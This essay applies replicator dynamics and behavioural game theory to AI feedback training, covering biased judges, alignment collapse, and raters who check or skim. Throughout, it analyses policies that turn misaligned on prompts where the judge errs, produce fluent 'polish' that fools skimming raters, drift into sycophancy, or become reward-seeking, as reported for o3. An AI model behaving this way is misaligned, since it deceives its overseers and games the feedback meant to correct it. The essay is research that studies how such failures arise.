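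Here x is the share of a population that uses some strategy, and f is that strategy's payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

*Replicator Dynamics*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of animals that either share food or fight for it. A sharer gets 2 units when it meets another sharer and 1 when it meets a fighter. A fighter gets 3 units when it meets a sharer and nothing when it meets another fighter. If 60% of the animals share, sharers average 1.6 units and fighters 1.8, so sharing becomes rarer. If only 40% share, sharers average 1.4 and fighters 1.2, so sharing spreads. The population settles at half sharers and half fighters, although no animal understands the game.

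The equation can also describe a single learner. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses replicator-like equations to describe both the shares of strategies in a population under natural selection and the probability that one learner chooses each action under reinforcement learning. For a language model, x could be the probability of giving a certain kind of answer.

### A judge with a favourite model

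Mattsson's 2025 paper *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* applies the replicator dynamics to feedback training. Two populations of models compete for a judge's approval, and each model gives either aligned or misaligned answers. A model's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge appears only in these payoffs and is not a player.

| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
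|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | a, b | 1 − ε, ε |
| Model 1 misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | c, d |

The error rate ε is how often the judge prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one. Model 1 wins with probability a when both models are aligned and c when both are misaligned. One answer always wins, so Model 2's probabilities of winning in those two cases are b = 1 − a and d = 1 − c.

If p is the aligned share of Model 1's population and q that of Model 2's, the replicator equations are

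rate of change of p = p(1 − p)[q(a − ε) + (1 − q)(1 − ε − c)]

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)[p(1 − a − ε) + (1 − p)(c − ε)]

The square brackets contain what each model gains by being aligned. The outcome depends on how the judge treats two equally aligned answers, as three cases with ε = 0.1 show.

With a = c = 0.5, the judge has no favourite. Both brackets equal 0.4 whatever the other population does, so both models become aligned.

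With a = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the judge strongly favours Model 2 when both models are aligned. Model 2 always gains from alignment, so it becomes aligned as q rises towards 1. When Model 2 is aligned, Model 1 wins 5% of comparisons if it is aligned and 10% if it is misaligned, so Model 1 becomes misaligned as p falls towards 0.

With a = c = 0.05, the judge also favours Model 2 when both models are misaligned, and no pair of strategies is stable. If Model 1 starts misaligned and Model 2 starts aligned, Model 2 wins 90% of comparisons but would win 95% if it became misaligned too, so it switches. Model 1 now wins 5% and would win 90% by becoming aligned. Once it does, Model 2 wins only 10% and would win 95% by returning to alignment. With both models aligned, Model 1 wins 5% and would win 10% by becoming misaligned, which returns both models to their starting strategies.

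Play settles with Model 1 misaligned and Model 2 aligned only if a < ε < c. Under the payoffs, Model 1 stays misaligned if a < ε, but Model 2 stays aligned only if 1 − ε > d, which requires c > ε. Mattsson instead states that play settles there when a and c are both below ε, which contradicts the payoffs.

When a = c = 0.05, the shares circle around a rest point at which 5.6% of Model 1's population and 94.4% of Model 2's are aligned. If both populations start half aligned, Model 1's aligned share swings between almost zero and about 70%, and Model 2's between about 30% and almost 100%. Over a full loop, the average shares equal the rest point. Model 1's share ends where it began, so its bracket, 0.85 − 0.9q, must average zero, which means q must average 94.4%. Mattsson's prediction is therefore roughly right as a long-run average, but it would be a poor guide to how either model behaves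 at a given time.

Both of the unequal outcomes also require a particular kind of judge. Under the noisy-rational formula, a preference for Model 2's style would affect every comparison. A style advantage large enough to limit an aligned Model 1 to 5% would limit a misaligned Model 1 to about 0.6% against an aligned rival, so Model 1 would still do better by being aligned. Model 1 gains from misalignment only if the judge's favouritism weakens when the answers differ in alignment, for instance because a successful bluff impresses the judge more than good style does. A judge who favours one model is therefore much less dangerous than one who favours a feature that a model can acquire by being misaligned.

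### Two answers from the same model

In ordinary feedback training, both answers usually come from one policy. If the software also randomises their order, two equally aligned answers each win half the time. If x is the aligned share of the policy's answers, Mattsson's game reduces to

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(½ − ε)

Alignment spreads if the judge errs less than half the time and disappears if the judge errs more often than that. Below one half, the error rate affects only how fast alignment spreads. The aligned share takes 11.5 units of time to grow from 1% to 50% with an error rate of 10%, and 92 units with an error rate of 45%.

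This sounds reassuring, since few raters do worse than a coin toss overall. But raters do better on some prompts than others. Consider a judge who errs 5% of the time on four fifths of prompts and 70% of the time on the rest, perhaps because they involve long arguments in which a confident mistake is hard to spot. The average error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%

A policy that can't tell the easy prompts from the hard ones has to treat them alike, so it responds to the average and becomes aligned on both. If it can tell them apart, it becomes aligned on the easy prompts and misaligned on the hard ones. It then wins 54% of its comparisons against a fully aligned policy, so a developer who relied on this judge would consider it an improvement.

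The failure can also appear late. If the policy starts 90% aligned on both kinds of prompt, its overall aligned share first rises to about 95%, because it improves quickly on the easy prompts. The share then falls to 80% as the policy slowly gets worse on the hard prompts. A developer who checked only during the early gains would not see the decline coming. A more capable policy is also more likely to tell easy prompts from hard ones, so a judge that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor.

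### Learning in circles

The circling in Mattsson's game is typical of a large class of learning rules. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their players use regularised learning, which means they favour strategies that have done well but do not switch to the best one at once. This family of methods includes the replicator dynamics. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players mix all their strategies, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The result holds even if the players use different methods from this family, and it also covers networks of players in zero-sum contests with one another.

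Nash learning, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in a direct comparison, is a contest of this type. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that follows the replicator dynamics from a start of 80% B and equal shares of the other two never settles at the equilibrium. A beats B, so it grows to about 95% of answers. C then rises to about 87%, and B returns to about 81%. Over a cycle the policy averages the equilibrium mixture of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, but users at any particular time would mostly get the same answer.

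Guarantees for Nash learning therefore differ in strength. Cai and colleagues list several methods, including SPPO and DNO, for which researchers have studied the convergence of the average of all the policies produced during training. For others, including INPO and COMAL, the results concern the last policy. Cai and colleagues prefer last-policy results because the stability guaranteed by the theory then applies to the finished model itself.

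The difference matters in practice because averaging the parameters of many language models does not average their answers. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each reply, or train a new model to imitate the mixture.

Cai and colleagues measure how far a policy is from equilibrium with the duality gap. Without a drift penalty, the gap is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's own lowest win rate. In the same example, a policy that always gives A loses to C 60% of the time, so its gap is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. A policy that always gives C loses to B 75% of the time, so its gap is 50 points. The equilibrium policy has a gap of zero. A developer can therefore check a finished policy without knowing the equilibrium, as long as the search for rivals is thorough and the table of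 preferences is accurate.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the circling. In Mattsson's game with a = c = 0.05, suppose both populations start half aligned and the drift penalty has τ = 0.1. Play then spirals inward instead of looping, and settles with 44% of Model 1's population and 97% of Model 2's aligned. These shares differ from the 5.6% and 94.4% of the game without the penalty, because the penalty makes the result stable partly by tying it to where training began.

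Guaranteeing convergence also takes more rounds when the penalty is weak. Munos and colleagues' bound on the distance from equilibrium in Nash learning falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds if the penalty strength τ is 0.1, and after about 800,000 if τ is 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and practical training may converge much faster.

No learning rule can guarantee that players will reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games, any fixed rule for moving from the players' current strategies to their next ones must fail to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. Those games are special cases, and a slight change in their payoffs could mean the proof no longer applies. But they also proved that for a substantial set of games, no such rule always reaches even an approximate equilibrium if the approximation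 must be close enough.

Suitable methods converge in Nash learning between two policies, so their theorem does not undermine it. The theorem matters more for predictions about larger systems, in which raters, reward models and several companies' policies adapt to one another. A proof that such a system has an equilibrium is little evidence that the system will reach it.

### A reward model that learns from the policy

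When developers retrain the reward model on fresh ratings, the policy influences its own future scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new ratings. They prove that the direction in which the policy should change to raise its eventual score has two parts:

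full gradient = ordinary policy gradient + steering term

The ordinary gradient treats the reward model as fixed. Standard training leaves out the steering term, which accounts for how the policy's answers will change the reward model at the next retraining.

As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose an answer of length L has a true quality of 2L − L², so the best length is 1. Raters score answers accurately, but the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a number w. Fitting w to answers of length L gives w = 2 − L.

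| Current length | True quality | Fitted w | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Writes longer answers |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | Writes longer answers |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Writes longer answers |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | Stops changing |

The reward model predicts the quality of the current answers perfectly after every retraining, but the policy still ends up producing worthless ones. The steering term here is −L, because longer answers lower w at the next retraining. Adding it to the ordinary gradient gives (2 − L) − L, which is zero at L = 1, the best length.

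Asking raters to compare answers would fix this example, because raters shown two current answers would prefer the shorter one as soon as L passed 1. But Gauthier and colleagues extend their results to comparisons, so switching to them is not a general solution. They call the failure "alignment collapse", and in their tests with small neural networks it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

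Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the steering term to training. They report that it prevented collapse in simulations and in training a small, billion-parameter Llama model. The theory behind it assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit and gets close to it before the policy changes again. Large neural networks don't generally have a single best fit, so the evidence for using the method at scale has to come from experiments.

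Foresight corrects the reward model's errors only to the extent that the ratings are accurate. If raters overvalue length and score each answer at 3L − L², the ordinary policy ends up at L = 3, where the true quality is −3. The foresighted policy stops at L = 1.5, where the true quality is 0.75. This is much better, but the answers are still too long because the policy has learned to predict biased ratings.

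### What repeated selection leaves behind

A feedback loop can also run through the training data. People share some AI answers and ignore others, and the shared ones may end up in the data for the next model. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model this with two selectors. The Owner, who represents the developer, filters answers for training. The Public then keeps some of the new model's answers by sharing or upvoting them. Each selector draws a pool of answers and picks from it using the noisy-rational formula.

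When selectors choose between two answers at a time, each round multiplies an answer's share of the data by twice its win rate, which is the discrete-time replicator dynamic. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common and selectors prefer the first in 73% of mixed pairs. Its share rises to about 62% after one round, 93% after five, and above 99% after ten. If the other 27% of choices came from people with a different but reasonable taste, the model now rarely gives the answers they prefer.

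Falahati and colleagues prove that the long-run result depends on how far the selectors agree.

| Owner's and Public's favourite answers | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they share |
| Entirely different | Those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best |

Agreement therefore speeds up the loss of variety. The Owner's advantage in the last row is less general, because the analysis assumes that each new model's output equals the Owner's selection. If the Owner and the Public instead filtered the data equally strongly in every round, using large pools, each round would multiply an answer's share by a factor proportional to e^(Owner's reward + Public's reward). The answer with the highest combined reward would survive, regardless of who filtered first.

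The starting distribution also has a lasting effect. If two styles are equally good and the first model uses them in a ratio of three to one, selection removes every worse style but keeps that ratio. An observer might conclude that people prefer the more common style, although nobody chose it over the other. In a real system with limited samples, chance would slowly shift the ratio and could eventually eliminate one style.

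Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two selectors have different favourites, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what only one of them favours, give them equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. They conclude that designers must decide which of the three to give up. Designers have less choice than this suggests, because the other theorems show that at least one side's favourites always disappear in this model.

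The loss of variety depends on the assumption that selected AI answers eventually make up nearly all of the training data. In the example with a 73% preference, if a tenth of each round's data came from the original even mix, the less popular kind of answer would level off at about 11% instead of vanishing.

Selection can work on whole models too, since developers build new models on the ones that tested well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that carry "beliefs". Each belief has a test score and a true value, and models with higher test scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well on the test but has negative value, so the term implies no intention.

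When test scores and true values were unrelated, 34.7% of beliefs in the final populations were deceptive, compared with the 25% expected at the start. When scores and values matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. The final test scores were almost the same in both cases, at about 0.4, so a developer who saw only those scores couldn't have told which populations held deceptive beliefs. Selecting more strongly for test scores made populations settle faster but hardly changed the proportion of deceptive beliefs.

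In another set of simulations, Eicher drew a tenth of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and the final deceptive share was 31.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also met the definition of deceptive. In the most complex simulations, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the evaluators improved, the tests adapted and new beliefs could enter the population. The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers, so these results illustrate how selection works and do not estimate how many real models are deceptive.

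### An AI with the wrong idea of its rater

The replicator dynamics assumes no beliefs. Economists also study learners who act sensibly on their beliefs but whose picture of the world leaves something out. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI. The agent has a limited set of explanations for the feedback it gets. The agent adopts whichever one best fits the results of its own past actions, then does what would be best if that explanation were true. A behaviour can last if it produces data that seem to justify it. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

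For example, an AI might assume that users approve of agreement exactly as often as they disapprove of correction. If it thinks users approve of agreement 60% of the time, it must also think they approve of correction 40% of the time.

| True approval of agreement | True approval of correction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | The AI keeps doing whatever it did first |
| 40% | 40% | The AI switches back and forth |

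In the first row, an AI that starts by agreeing with users gets 60% approval and infers that correcting them would get 40%, so it keeps agreeing and never learns that correction would do better. An AI that starts by correcting users gets 70% approval and has no reason to stop. In the second row, the AI gets 40% approval whichever it does, so it always infers that the alternative would get 60%.

Xu and colleagues prove that sycophancy can be either a stable habit or an endless alternation, depending on the rewards. They report that experiments with six model families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, matched their predictions. They conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe about its situation, because changing the rewards may not correct a false belief.

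Ordinary feedback training has some protection against this trap because it samples answers and scores them. As long as some of the samples are corrections, their higher approval rate will show up in the rewards, and the policy does not have to infer how users would react to them. The trap is more plausible for a policy that has almost stopped producing corrections, or for a model that reasons about what its evaluators want, as the late versions of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiments seemed to do.

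### How closely training follows the equation

If every answer has a fixed score, running the replicator dynamics for time t = 1/τ gives exactly the same policy as perfect feedback training with a drift penalty τ. The replicator dynamics multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(t × score), the training multiplies it by e^(score/τ), and both rescale the results. Weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.25 therefore has the same effect as running the replicator dynamics four times as long.

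In actual training, the simplest method adjusts a policy's preference for each kind of answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, so rare answers become common more slowly than the replicator dynamics predicts. With two kinds of answer and a constant difference in reward, the replicator dynamics takes about as long to raise the better kind from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. Simple gradient training takes about seven times as long for the first increase as for the second. A variant called the natural policy gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, matches the replicator dynamics in such simple cases.

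A more important departure from the equation is that a language model's answers share parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a "replicator-like" equation for this in reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In it, the change in an answer's probability depends on its current probability, the rewards of the other answers the policy produces, how strongly a change to each of those answers carries over to this one, and random variation from sampling. Training can therefore discourage a correct strategy if it is less general than its competitors, which would not happen if each strategy's probability changed only according to its own reward.

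The judge with the 18% error rate could benefit from carry-over between prompts. If learning on an easy prompt carries over to a hard one at more than about a ninth of its strength, aligned answers initially become more common on the hard prompts too, because the easy prompts are more numerous and give a stronger training signal. In simple gradient training, though, this help fades once nearly all answers to easy prompts are aligned and little is left to correct, while the judge's mistakes on the hard prompts continue.

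In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The replicator dynamics has a simple counterpart, in which a trait's share grows at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward. If 20% of answers show a trait and those answers earn 0.1 units more reward than the rest, the trait's share initially grows by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points per unit of time.

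The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours traits that are useful across many tasks, such as trying to work out what gets rewarded. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

The reason is that a habit useful in only one task gets less practice as the number of tasks grows, while a general strategy gets practice in all of them. Suppose a general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than the special habit for each task, the two are equally effective, and training lasts 10 units of time, split evenly among the tasks. With one task, the general strategy stays a thousand times rarer. With four tasks, each special habit gets 2.5 units of practice, and the general strategy ends up in 64% of the answers that use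 either. With ten tasks, the figure is 89%.

This calculation assumes that practice on one task carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training. The evidence that reward-seeking grows is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that it increased during a single training run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find an increase. The two models differ in size, training tasks and amount of training, any of which could explain the different results.

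## Game models with limited players

Behavioural game theory, which economists have built largely from laboratory experiments, describes players who think only so far about what others will do and who make mistakes. People who rate AI answers are like this. They do more than drift towards whatever has worked before, since they may suspect that a confident answer conceals something and look into it, but they don't calculate an equilibrium.

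### Guessing two thirds of the average

In one of the field's best-known experiments, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all reason this way and pick 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

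Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game. Their average guess was 36.7, and nobody chose zero. Two thirds of 36.7 is about 24, so a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of zero would have lost. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, as if people had reasoned for one or two steps. At most a tenth reflected three or more steps.

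Level-k models formalise this pattern. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a variant in which each player believes that the others think varying numbers of steps ahead, but always fewer than the player does. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose average the researchers estimate from data.

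"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" suggests that players in many games think an average of 1.5 steps ahead. At that average, 22% of players choose at random, 33% think one step ahead, 25% think two steps ahead and the rest think further. In a game where players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to be random players and 60% to be one-step players. Together those players would guess 40 on average, so the two-step player guesses 27. The average guess for the whole group is about 33, close to what experimenters usually see.

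When the same group plays repeatedly, guesses fall towards zero. Nagel found that this was because people started each later round from the previous round's average instead of 50, not because they reasoned more deeply. The most common depth was two steps in every round. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium that none of its members has worked out.

### Noisy players with correct beliefs

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, limited their players in another way, by extending the noisy-rational formula to games:

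P(action a) = exp(β × u(a)) / sum of exp(β × u) over all actions

Here u(a) is a player's expected payoff from action a, given how the others actually behave. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's choices follow this formula and every player correctly anticipates the others' errors. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors disappear.

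| Model | What players believe about the others | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The truth | Always the best option |
| Quantal response equilibrium | The truth | Better options more often |
| Level-k | Everyone thinks exactly one step less | The best option |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Everyone thinks less, by varying amounts | The best option |
| Quantal level-k | Everyone thinks less | Better options more often |

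### How well the models predict people

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared these models on ten sets of experiments covering 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the others, so flexibility alone couldn't give a model a high score. In 82% of the games, at least one participant chose an action that no Nash equilibrium allows, so the researchers had to add random errors to Nash equilibrium before scoring it. Even with these errors, it predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten sets.

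Quantal level-k did best overall. Models with only noise did best on some data sets and models with only limited reasoning on others, which suggests that people reason to a limited depth and also choose noisily. A rater may misjudge what the AI is likely to do and also act inconsistently on that judgement.

A much larger experiment gives a similar ranking. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two options per player for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They scored each model on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with one step of reasoning, noisy choice and a dislike of risk scored 82%.

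Letting the amount of noise vary from game to game closed most of the remaining gap, and a two-step model with this change reached 96%. People's choices were noisier in games that required more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs. People also took longer over these games and felt less sure of their choices. This supports the earlier criticism of reward models that use one β for every question.

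### Human opponents in security games

Security agencies have used game theory to schedule guards and patrols, because attackers can easily avoid predictable ones. Most early systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*.

Suppose one guard protects two buildings. An attack does 2 units of damage at the larger building and 1 at the smaller, but none if the guard is there. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the guard should spend 67% of the time at the larger building, which makes both targets equally attractive and limits the expected damage to 0.67. A noisy attacker with β = 1 sometimes attacks the larger building even when it is the worse target. The guard should then spend 78% of the time at the larger building, and the expected damage falls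 to 0.64. But if the attacker is actually rational, they will always attack the smaller building, and the expected damage rises to 0.78.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this risk is worth taking. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, describe a method called MATCH that protects against human error without modelling it in detail. MATCH had outperformed the leading behavioural model, but the researchers then outperformed MATCH with a better one. A later study, *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, improved predictions further by adding elements of prospect theory, although its participants did not distort probabilities as prospect theory predicts. The general approach of modelling human behaviour therefore transferred to a new task better than the specific assumption about how people distort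 probabilities.

In security games, the defender uses a model of human error to exploit an attacker's weaknesses. In feedback training, the human rater is the defender, and the policy can find the rater's weaknesses by trial and error. A developer would need a model of the rater's errors to work out where the rater needs help.

### A rater who can check or skim

A variant of the earlier game between a policy and a judge shows how much the kind of limitation matters. The policy can answer carefully or produce polish, meaning fluent text with little substance. The rater can check the answer or skim it. Answering carefully lowers the policy's payoff by 0.3, and checking lowers the rater's by 0.2. Before these deductions, the policy gets 1 for a careful answer, 1 for polish that the rater skims and 0 for polish that the rater checks. The rater gets 1 for a careful answer, 1 for catching polish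 and 0 for skimming it. Each cell lists the policy's payoff first.

| | Rater checks | Rater skims |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers carefully | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 1 |
| Policy produces polish | 0, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

Both players randomise in the Nash equilibrium, as in the earlier game. The rater checks 30% of answers, and 20% of all answers are polish. At these rates, each player does equally well with either option.

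Now suppose the rater is limited but the policy still optimises perfectly, as very thorough training might make it do. The rater's choices follow

log-odds of checking = β × (share of polish − 0.2) + h

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of checking divided by the probability of skimming. The first term is the quantal response, because checking is worth 0.2 less than skimming when no answers are polish and gains value as polish becomes more common. The second term, h, is a habit that has nothing to do with payoffs. A negative h makes the rater skim more.

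| Rater | Share of polish | Answers checked | Rater's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 20% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Noisy (β = 5) | 3% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Noisy, with a habit of skimming (β = 5, h = −2) | 43% | 30% | 0.64 |
| Always checks 10% of answers | 100% | 10% | 0.08 |

The noisy rater does better than the rational one. When 20% of answers are polish, checking and skimming are equally good, so a noisy rater checks half the answers at random. This is more than the 30% checking rate at which polish breaks even, so the policy produces less polish. As polish becomes rarer, the rater has less reason to check, and checking falls to 30% when only 3% of answers are polish.

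The habit of skimming has the opposite effect. At 20% polish, this rater checks only 12% of answers, so polish gets more reward than care and the policy produces more of it. The rater gradually checks more, but doesn't reach 30% until 43% of answers are polished. If a rater always checks 10% of answers, the policy ends up producing only polish.

Noise pulls the checking rate towards 50%, whereas this habit pulls it towards zero, so whether noise helps depends on how much checking is needed. If a careful answer reduced the policy's payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the rater would have to check 60% of answers to remove the advantage of polish. Checking half of them at random would no longer be enough, and the noisy rater would face polish 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the rational rater. This could matter for difficult tasks, where careful work takes the most effort.

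The effect of higher stakes also depends on the rater's limitation. Doubling all of the rater's payoffs and costs is equivalent to raising β from 5 to 10. This lowers polish from 43% to 32% for the rater with the skimming habit, but raises it from 3% to 12% for the rater who is only noisy, because that rater makes fewer of the needless checks that had kept polish low. Developers should therefore find out what kind of mistakes their raters make before raising pay for accuracy.

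The rater checks exactly 30% of answers in the first three cases, so a developer who recorded only how often raters check could not tell 3% polish from 43% polish.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help the rater. A level-1 rater expects the policy to choose at random between careful answers and polish, so it checks every answer, since checking is worth 0.8 and skimming only 0.5. A level-2 rater expects a level-1 policy, which answers carefully because a random rater would catch half of all polish. The level-2 rater therefore skims everything. If all raters are one of these two kinds and fewer than 30% are level 1, a policy that optimises against them will produce only polish.

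One remedy is to have the software, rather than the rater, decide when to check. If it requires a check on a random 35% of answers, polish earns at most 0.65 and the policy always answers carefully. The rater then averages up to 0.93, more than any rater in the table. This works only if a check reliably exposes polish, which is a strong assumption for long or technical answers.

### How skimming becomes a habit

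Camerer and Ho's 1999 theory of experience-weighted attraction offers one possible explanation for such a habit. Players give each option a score, called its "attraction", based on past payoffs, with older payoffs counting less. They add the full payoff of the option they chose to its score, and a fraction δ of the payoff the other option would have given to that option's score. They choose options with higher attractions more often. If δ = 0, players learn only from the payoffs they received, and if δ = 1, they learn just as much from the payoffs they would have received.

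Suppose δ = 0.5 and a rater skims a careful answer. Skimming gains 1 and checking gains half of 0.8, or 0.4. If the answer was polish and the rater finds out, skimming gains nothing and checking still gains 0.4. But raters often don't find out, and then the answer looks the same to them as a careful one, so being fooled strengthens their habit of skimming.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar process among people who use AI in their work. Hila distinguishes five strategies:

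- examining an answer critically and accepting only conclusions one can justify oneself
- developing an answer with the AI over several turns
- checking the AI's answer before using it
- checking only when the stakes are high
- accepting answers by default

People move between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who mainly want to produce a lot of work tend to end up accepting answers by default, because fluent answers hide errors that might otherwise make them more careful. Hila calls this "throughput lock-in".

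The checking game shows how this could happen. At the Nash equilibrium, 20% of answers are polish and the rater checks 30% of answers, so the rater catches polish in only 6% of all answers. A rater who mistook 6% for the true rate of polish would stop checking, since checking is worthwhile only when that rate exceeds 20%. If the rater checked 30% of answers, 67% of all answers would have to be polish before the rater caught it in 20% of all answers. The rater could avoid this mistake by calculating the rate of polish from only the answers they had checked.

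Hila also argues that choices that make sense for each user can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but each person gains by not checking. User feedback seems to fit. Someone who verifies an answer before clicking thumbs-up does all the work of checking it, while all users of the next model share any improvement. Paid raters differ because an employer can require them to check.

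Hila's equations list the factors that make people change strategy, but not how strongly each one acts, so they can't predict how many people will end up in each group.

### Can developers fit these models to raters?

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in a single game if researchers may freely choose how each player's errors are distributed. With that freedom, a good fit in one game is no evidence for the theory. The usual formula with a single β is more restrictive, though in very simple games it may still rule out little.

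Suppose raters check 30% of answers when 43% are polish. A rater with a β of 5 and a skimming habit of −2 fits this, but so does one who ignores the amount of polish and always checks 30%. Their behaviour differs only when the amount of polish changes. At 80% polish, the rater with the skimming habit would check 73% of answers, while the unresponsive rater would still check 30%. Haile and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which hold the assumptions about errors fixed across related games and examine how behaviour changes. A developer could run one by adding known examples of polish to the rating queue at different rates.

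Parameters may also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Camerer and colleagues recommended an average of 1.5 thinking steps, but when Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to their combined data, they got values between 0.51 and 0.59. They also found that the best-fitting parameters of quantal level-k did not make sense as descriptions of how people think, and that a simpler model predicted better. Most of these experiments involved two players making a single decision with a small table of payoffs, whereas raters make many decisions in a row without being shown the payoffs.

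The AI's answers also change during training. If the new ones are harder to judge, Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that raters' choices will become noisier. In the checking game, lowering β from 5 to 2 raises polish from 43% to 78% for the rater with the skimming habit. A developer who measured β on the old answers would be too optimistic about the new ones. Even if the parameters are right, training may circle around these percentages instead of settling at them.

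Neither the laboratory studies nor Hila's theory fits such a model to ratings from feedback training. The β of 5 and the habit of −2 are therefore illustrations, not estimates of how real raters behave. To estimate them, a developer would need to record whether raters checked each answer, for example by opening its sources or running its code, and not just which answer they preferred.

### Language models in place of people

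Collecting such data is expensive, so researchers might use language models in place of human raters, but some evidence suggests that feedback training itself makes models worse substitutes. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further, typically on data that included human preferences. The study measured how well the probabilities each model gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" matched 10,050 decisions by real people.

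In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a naive or emotional person, did not remove this advantage. The advantage was large in bargaining and negotiation but fairly small in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar coordination game.

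The result reversed for single decisions. The further-trained model did better in 57 of 71 pairs on Zhu and colleagues' games and in most comparisons on simple lotteries. Even in the bargaining game, it usually did better in the first round, though it was almost always worse from the second round on.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that this training teaches models to predict behaviour people approve of, which differs from what people do once they have a history of favours and grudges. They add that people's behaviour in one-shot games is closer to the theory's predictions. This is only partly true of Zhu and colleagues' games, where the Nash prediction has a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices but captures only 24% of what a neural network can predict. The human participants in the multi-round games were also playing against language models, without knowing this for certain.

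A single rating resembles a one-shot decision, so a model trained on human feedback might imitate it reasonably well. A habit of skimming develops over many ratings, so a base model may be the better choice for imitating it. Companies often don't release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers may have trouble testing this on those models.

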